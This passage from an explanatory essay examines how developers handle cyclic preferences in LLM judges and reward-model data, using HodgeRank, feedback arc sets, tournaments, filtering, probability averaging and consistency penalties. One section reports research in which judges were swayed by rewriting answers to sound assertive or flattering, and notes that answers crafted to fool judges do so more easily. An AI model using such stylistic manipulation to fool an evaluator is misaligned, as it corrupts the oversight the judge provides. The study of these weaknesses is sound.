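|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C over A | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

The scores rank the options A, B, C, with A ahead of C by 1. This reverses the weakest judgment. People chose C over A 62% of the time, but the scores give that choice a probability of only 27%. The two stronger judgments, A over B and B over C, keep their direction, but each falls from 88% to 62%.

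The remainder also measures how much the ranking leaves unexplained. The squared strengths add up to 8.25, and the squared remainders add up to 6.75, or 82% of that. The calculation takes little compute even for thousands of options, because it only requires solving linear equations with one unknown per option.

HodgeRank can leave a remainder even when preferences are transitive. For example, if people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 90% of the time, no Bradley–Terry scores fit those choices exactly, and HodgeRank leaves a remainder of 0.73 on each comparison.

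### Deleting as few judgments as possible

A developer could instead delete enough judgments to break every cycle. The smallest set that does this is called a minimum feedback arc set. If the judgments have different weights, it is the set with the lowest total weight. In the example above, that means deleting C over A, which gives the same ranking as HodgeRank without weakening the other two judgments.

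The two methods can give different results for a spectrum. In the earlier example with ten options, people prefer each option to the one before it 90% of the time, but prefer the first to the last 95% of the time. The log-odds are 2.20 for each step and 2.94 for the comparison between the first and last options. If every comparison has equal weight, the log-odds add up to 22.7 around the loop, and HodgeRank assigns a tenth of this, 2.27, to the remainder on each comparison. Subtracting the remainder leaves −0.07 for each step and 0.67 for the first-to-last comparison, so HodgeRank reverses all nine steps and keeps only the preference for the first option over the last.

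The minimum feedback arc set contains only one step, because each step weighs less than the comparison between the first and last options. But the nine steps have equal weight, so the method gives no basis for choosing which one to delete. Each choice puts a different option at the top of the ranking. Handfield faced the same difficulty with the series of pains.

Both results depend on how many comparisons there are of each pair. If each neighbouring pair is compared twice as often as the two ends, and the developer weights the pairs accordingly, both methods keep all nine steps and reverse the preference between the ends.

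Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, even when the data include every pair, so no known method always finds the exact answer in a time that grows only as a power of the number of options. One exact method works through every subset of the options. This is easy for 20 options, which have about a million subsets, but 50 options have about a quadrillion. Faster methods usually give only an approximate answer. This rarely matters for training data with a few answers per prompt, since four answers have only 24 possible orders.

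### Tournaments between models

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare each model with one fixed opponent. This always gives a consistent order of models, but the order can depend on the opponent. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the opponent in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into scores. They checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The tournament raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. It raised the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, from 82.1% to 86.3%.

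Those Kendall figures imply that switching from a single opponent to a tournament reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190, after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. Without that correction, the number fell from 35 to 30. So correcting for length fixed 18 pairs in the single-opponent ranking, while switching to a tournament fixed only four or five.

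A full tournament between 20 models requires 190 pairings, compared with 19 when they all face the same opponent, and each pairing covers every instruction in the benchmark. Adding one model to a leaderboard of M models takes M − 1 pairings. Xu and colleagues also propose a method that needs only about log₂ M, which is five instead of 19 for a leaderboard of 20. It repeatedly matches the new model with opponents near its estimated strength, much like a binary search, and its rankings agree with the human ranking almost as well as the full tournament's do.

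The tournament makes a leaderboard depend less on the choice of opponent, but the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, still gives cyclic verdicts on individual instructions. Anyone who trains a model on those verdicts still trains it on the cycles.

### Filtering the training data

The method in *ELSPR* removes inconsistent verdicts before training. Qwen2.5-Max, a large language model, compared answers from 14 other models to each question, judging every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The filter then works in three steps:

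1. Find groups of answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other and back.
2. Rank the answers in each group by their number of wins.
3. Keep only the verdicts that agree with this ranking.

The filter discarded about 20% of the verdicts, and a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was then trained on the rest. On test questions, an average of 50.5% of answers were in inconsistent groups, compared with 64.3% when the same model was trained on all the verdicts. Discarding a random 20% brought no comparable improvement.

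These shares are much higher than the cycle rates reported earlier because one loop can add a whole group of answers to the count. Ties also count as links in both directions, so if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three answers belong to an inconsistent group even though there is no strict cycle.

Agreement with people rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, agreed with people 68.9% of the time, even though 68.0% of the answers it judged were in inconsistent groups. The smaller judge became more consistent than its teacher but still agreed with people slightly less often.

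The filter could also discard a verdict in a spectrum that should be kept. Suppose a judge compares every pair of pains in the earlier table and always prefers the shorter one, except that it prefers the hangnail to the torture. Experiences 1 and 2 then have eight wins each, experience 3 has seven, and so on down to one each for experiences 9 and 10. The filter discards the hangnail's win over torture because it contradicts this ranking. It also discards the verdicts on 1 against 2 and on 9 against 10, because the judge chose a winner in pairs that the ranking treats as ties. The remaining 42 verdicts fit a ranking with torture at or near the top. The minimum feedback arc set contains only the hangnail's win, so removing it would also leave torture ranked first.

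*Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), describes a much larger filtering project that did not look for cycles. It started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. People checked a small part of them, using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs using similar examples that people had checked as a guide. Scorers trained on these labels then helped to select comparisons from the rest, and language models judged many of the disputed ones again. The project discarded 14 million comparisons, leaving 26 million.

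An 8-billion-parameter scorer trained on the selected comparisons averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open scorer, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

Much of the gain came from human checkers. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone improved the average by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Removing the cycles therefore takes the checkers' time and means losing the 35% of comparisons that the filter rejected.

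This kind of filter would also affect cycles. In the ten-option example, a scorer trained only on the steps would assign a probability close to 1 that the verdict on the ends was a mistake. Whether that verdict stayed in the data would then depend on how the language models judged the same pair. The filter could also treat a real difference between people as an error, and a benchmark built around one preferred answer would not reveal this.

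### Changing how the judge answers

A language model gives a probability to each possible verdict, but developers usually record only the most probable one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested using the probabilities instead. Suppose a judge prefers A with 90% probability when A comes first, but only 40% when A comes second. Its most probable verdicts contradict each other, so the result is a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65%, because the judge favoured A more strongly in one order than it favoured B in the other.

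The table shows how often two models from 2024 gave intransitive verdicts on three answers. Both models wrote a short explanation before giving a verdict.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Compare pairs, combine the two most probable verdicts | 2.6% | 23.4% |
| Compare pairs, average the probabilities | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Score each answer alone | At most 0.6% | At most 0.1% |

Part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties, since averaging makes exact ties less likely. The test counts a failure whenever A beats B and B beats or ties with C, but A does not beat C, so ties can cause a failure without a strict cycle.

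Averaging requires access to the model's probabilities, but no more runs than asking in both orders. It also raised the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, from 68.9% to 74.2% for Llama and from 88.4% to 88.6% for GPT-4o.

Scoring each answer separately can remove cycles completely if the developer keeps one number per answer. Wang and colleagues also compared the full range of scores a judge might give, using the probability that a random score for one answer would beat a random score for another. These comparisons can form a cycle for the same reason the three gambles with coloured marbles can, which explains the small rates in the last row.

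Single scores also need far fewer runs than pairwise comparisons, but their effect on accuracy depends on the judge. Without written explanations, GPT-4o was right 88.0% of the time with single scores and 90.5% with pairwise comparisons. Llama was more accurate with single scores (79.3%) than with either version of pairwise comparisons.

A single score can also hide small differences. When Wang and colleagues took only the most probable score on a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama did so in 35%. Averaging over the possible scores separated most of these pairs and picked the better answer about 70% of the time.

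Pairwise comparisons have a different weakness, which is that an answer's style can sway the judge more easily. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models as judges. They rewrote the answer a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing its factual content. The judges then switched their preference about 35% of the time when comparing pairs, but 9% of the time when scoring answers separately.

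Another test makes it unlikely that single scores resist such changes only because they are less sensitive to everything. When the worse answer failed to follow an instruction, two larger judges still identified it reliably from single scores, even after it became more assertive. Their pairwise verdicts became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions.

However, a developer who switches to single scores to avoid cycles exchanges one set of biases for another. Tripathi and colleagues note that different raters may use the same scale differently, and that a rater who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that answers written to fool a judge do so more easily when the judge scores each answer alone.

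### Training the model to be consistent

Chadwick and colleagues correct a model's answers after it gives them, which leaves the model unchanged. Andrews instead proposes penalties that developers could use during training. Each penalty is zero when some coherent set of probabilities or preferences would explain all the model's answers:

- For forecasts, the penalty is the guaranteed profit from the best Dutch book, calculated as in the study of stock forecasts.
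- For purchases, it is the proportion by which the budgets must shrink before the cycles disappear.
- For investments, it measures how far the model's choices are from maximising expected utility with one set of probabilities and one utility function.

The household that bought apples and oranges shows how the second penalty works. Each week it spent $9 when it could have bought the other week's basket for $6. If we count a basket as passed over only when it cost less than two-thirds of the budget, neither choice shows a strict preference and the cycle disappears. This shrinks the budgets by a third, so the penalty is 1/3. Andrews uses this measure instead of the money pump index because the index can jump when a purchase changes slightly, which could make it awkward to train on.

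These penalties need no human labels, because a developer can invent the problems and check the model's answers against each other. But each penalty requires answers to several related questions, and the number of questions grows quickly if the developer checks every combination of outcomes. Four outcomes form 14 events, and ten form 1,022. Once the answers are collected, the calculation is manageable. The Dutch-book penalty takes one linear program, and the others take a short series of checks.

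Andrews reports no training run with these penalties, but he describes related experiments. Betz and Richardson made small language models' probabilities more coherent by training the models on their own output. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce inconsistencies in their predictions. Pres and colleagues argue more generally for training models to give consistent answers to related questions. Dragonevskiy identified the problem this would address, that ordinary training never compares answers to the same question in different styles. But most of this evidence concerns beliefs, so it doesn't show how well such training would remove preference cycles.

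A developer could adapt the idea to pairwise preferences by penalising HodgeRank's circular remainder. But this would also penalise the transitive preferences above, where people make each of three choices 90% of the time. To avoid the penalty, the model would have to become more certain about A and C than people are, or less certain about the other pairs. A penalty that applied only when the preferred options formed a cycle would avoid this distortion.

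Consistency training can also reward a useless rule. A model that always chose the alphabetically first option would have no cycles. Andrews accepts that a coherent model can have terrible goals, so he recommends these penalties only as a supplement to other training.

### Which order is right?

All these methods can make preferences more consistent, and some guarantee a ranking. None can show whether the mistake was in the steps of a spectrum or in the judgment about its extremes. HodgeRank and the minimum feedback arc set resolve cycles using the number and strength of the comparisons, while a filter keeps or drops comparisons based on how well they agree with other judgments. The philosophical reasons for rejecting a step, such as a threshold where a pain stops being awful, do not depend on how many labels each pair has.

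Adding long-range comparisons makes the conflict visible, but there can be many of them. A spectrum of 26 options has 25 neighbouring pairs and 325 pairs in total. The extra comparisons still may not settle which end should come first.

Suppose a judge compares all 45 pairs of pains in the earlier table. It prefers the shorter pain when the two are close together there and the milder one when they are further apart. The ranking by number of wins depends on the distance at which the judge switches.

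| The judge prefers the shorter pain up to | Wins for each of experiences 1 to 5 | Wins for each of experiences 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four places apart | 4 | 5 |
| Five places apart | 5 | 4 |

The two judges disagree about only five of the 45 pairs, those exactly five places apart. Yet torture ties for last place in the first judge's ranking and for first place in the second's. If every preference has the same strength, HodgeRank also produces these rankings. Both judges prefer the hangnail to torture and accept every small step towards torture, but neither ranking comes from deciding which of those judgments was wrong.

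Asking for a whole ranking forces the judge to make that decision, and it can also take fewer prompts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o ranked six answers in one prompt, and its ranking agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 30 prompts, and without written explanations those comparisons agreed with people 85.9% of the time. Asking directly for a ranking was more accurate than asking GPT-4o to list its pairwise verdicts first, but the result depended more on the order of the answers in the prompt.

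The order of two answers can also depend on what else is on the list. When Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama 3 models to rank three answers and then replaced one answer, the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. Each ranking was transitive, but the rankings together could not come from a single fixed order. Some of these reversals could be justified if an outcome's value depends on the available alternatives, as Voorhoeve suggests it might, but for ordinary answers to a prompt they look more like mistakes.

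A developer who collects only the final ranking cannot tell whether the judge ever had a cycle. Collecting pairwise verdicts first would show which ones the judge gives up when ranking all the options. A judge who gives up one of the intermediate verdicts needs a different correction from one who decides that enough years with a hangnail are worse than torture. Collecting both takes more labels, and it shows only what the judge believes after seeing the conflict, which could still be wrong.

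Developers could also let judges say that they cannot rank two options. Offering judges a tie is a poor substitute. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties made intransitive verdicts more common. In *ELSPR*'s tests, allowing ties raised Qwen2.5-Max's average share of answers in inconsistent groups from 68.0% to 76.6%. Some of the increase could come from ties that meant "I can't tell", because treating these as equality creates conflicts that leaving the pair unranked would not.

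Even if a developer correctly records that people cannot rank two options, a scorer fitted to the data can still rank them. Suppose people cannot rank options 5 and 6 in the ten-option example, and the developer leaves that pair out of the data. The other eight comparisons between neighboring options and the comparison between the first and last no longer form a cycle, so the scores can match all nine exactly. But multiplying the odds from those nine comparisons gives odds of 9⁸ × 19, or about 818 million to 1, that option 5 is better than option 6, even though people said they could not rank that pair.

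A second gap, like the one in Handfield's answer, would prevent this inference. The data would not determine how the two groups of options compare. Any scorer that ranked them would have to get that ranking from somewhere else, such as its other training or its starting values. To preserve the gaps, a developer would need a model that can leave options unranked and an agent with a rule for choosing between unranked options.
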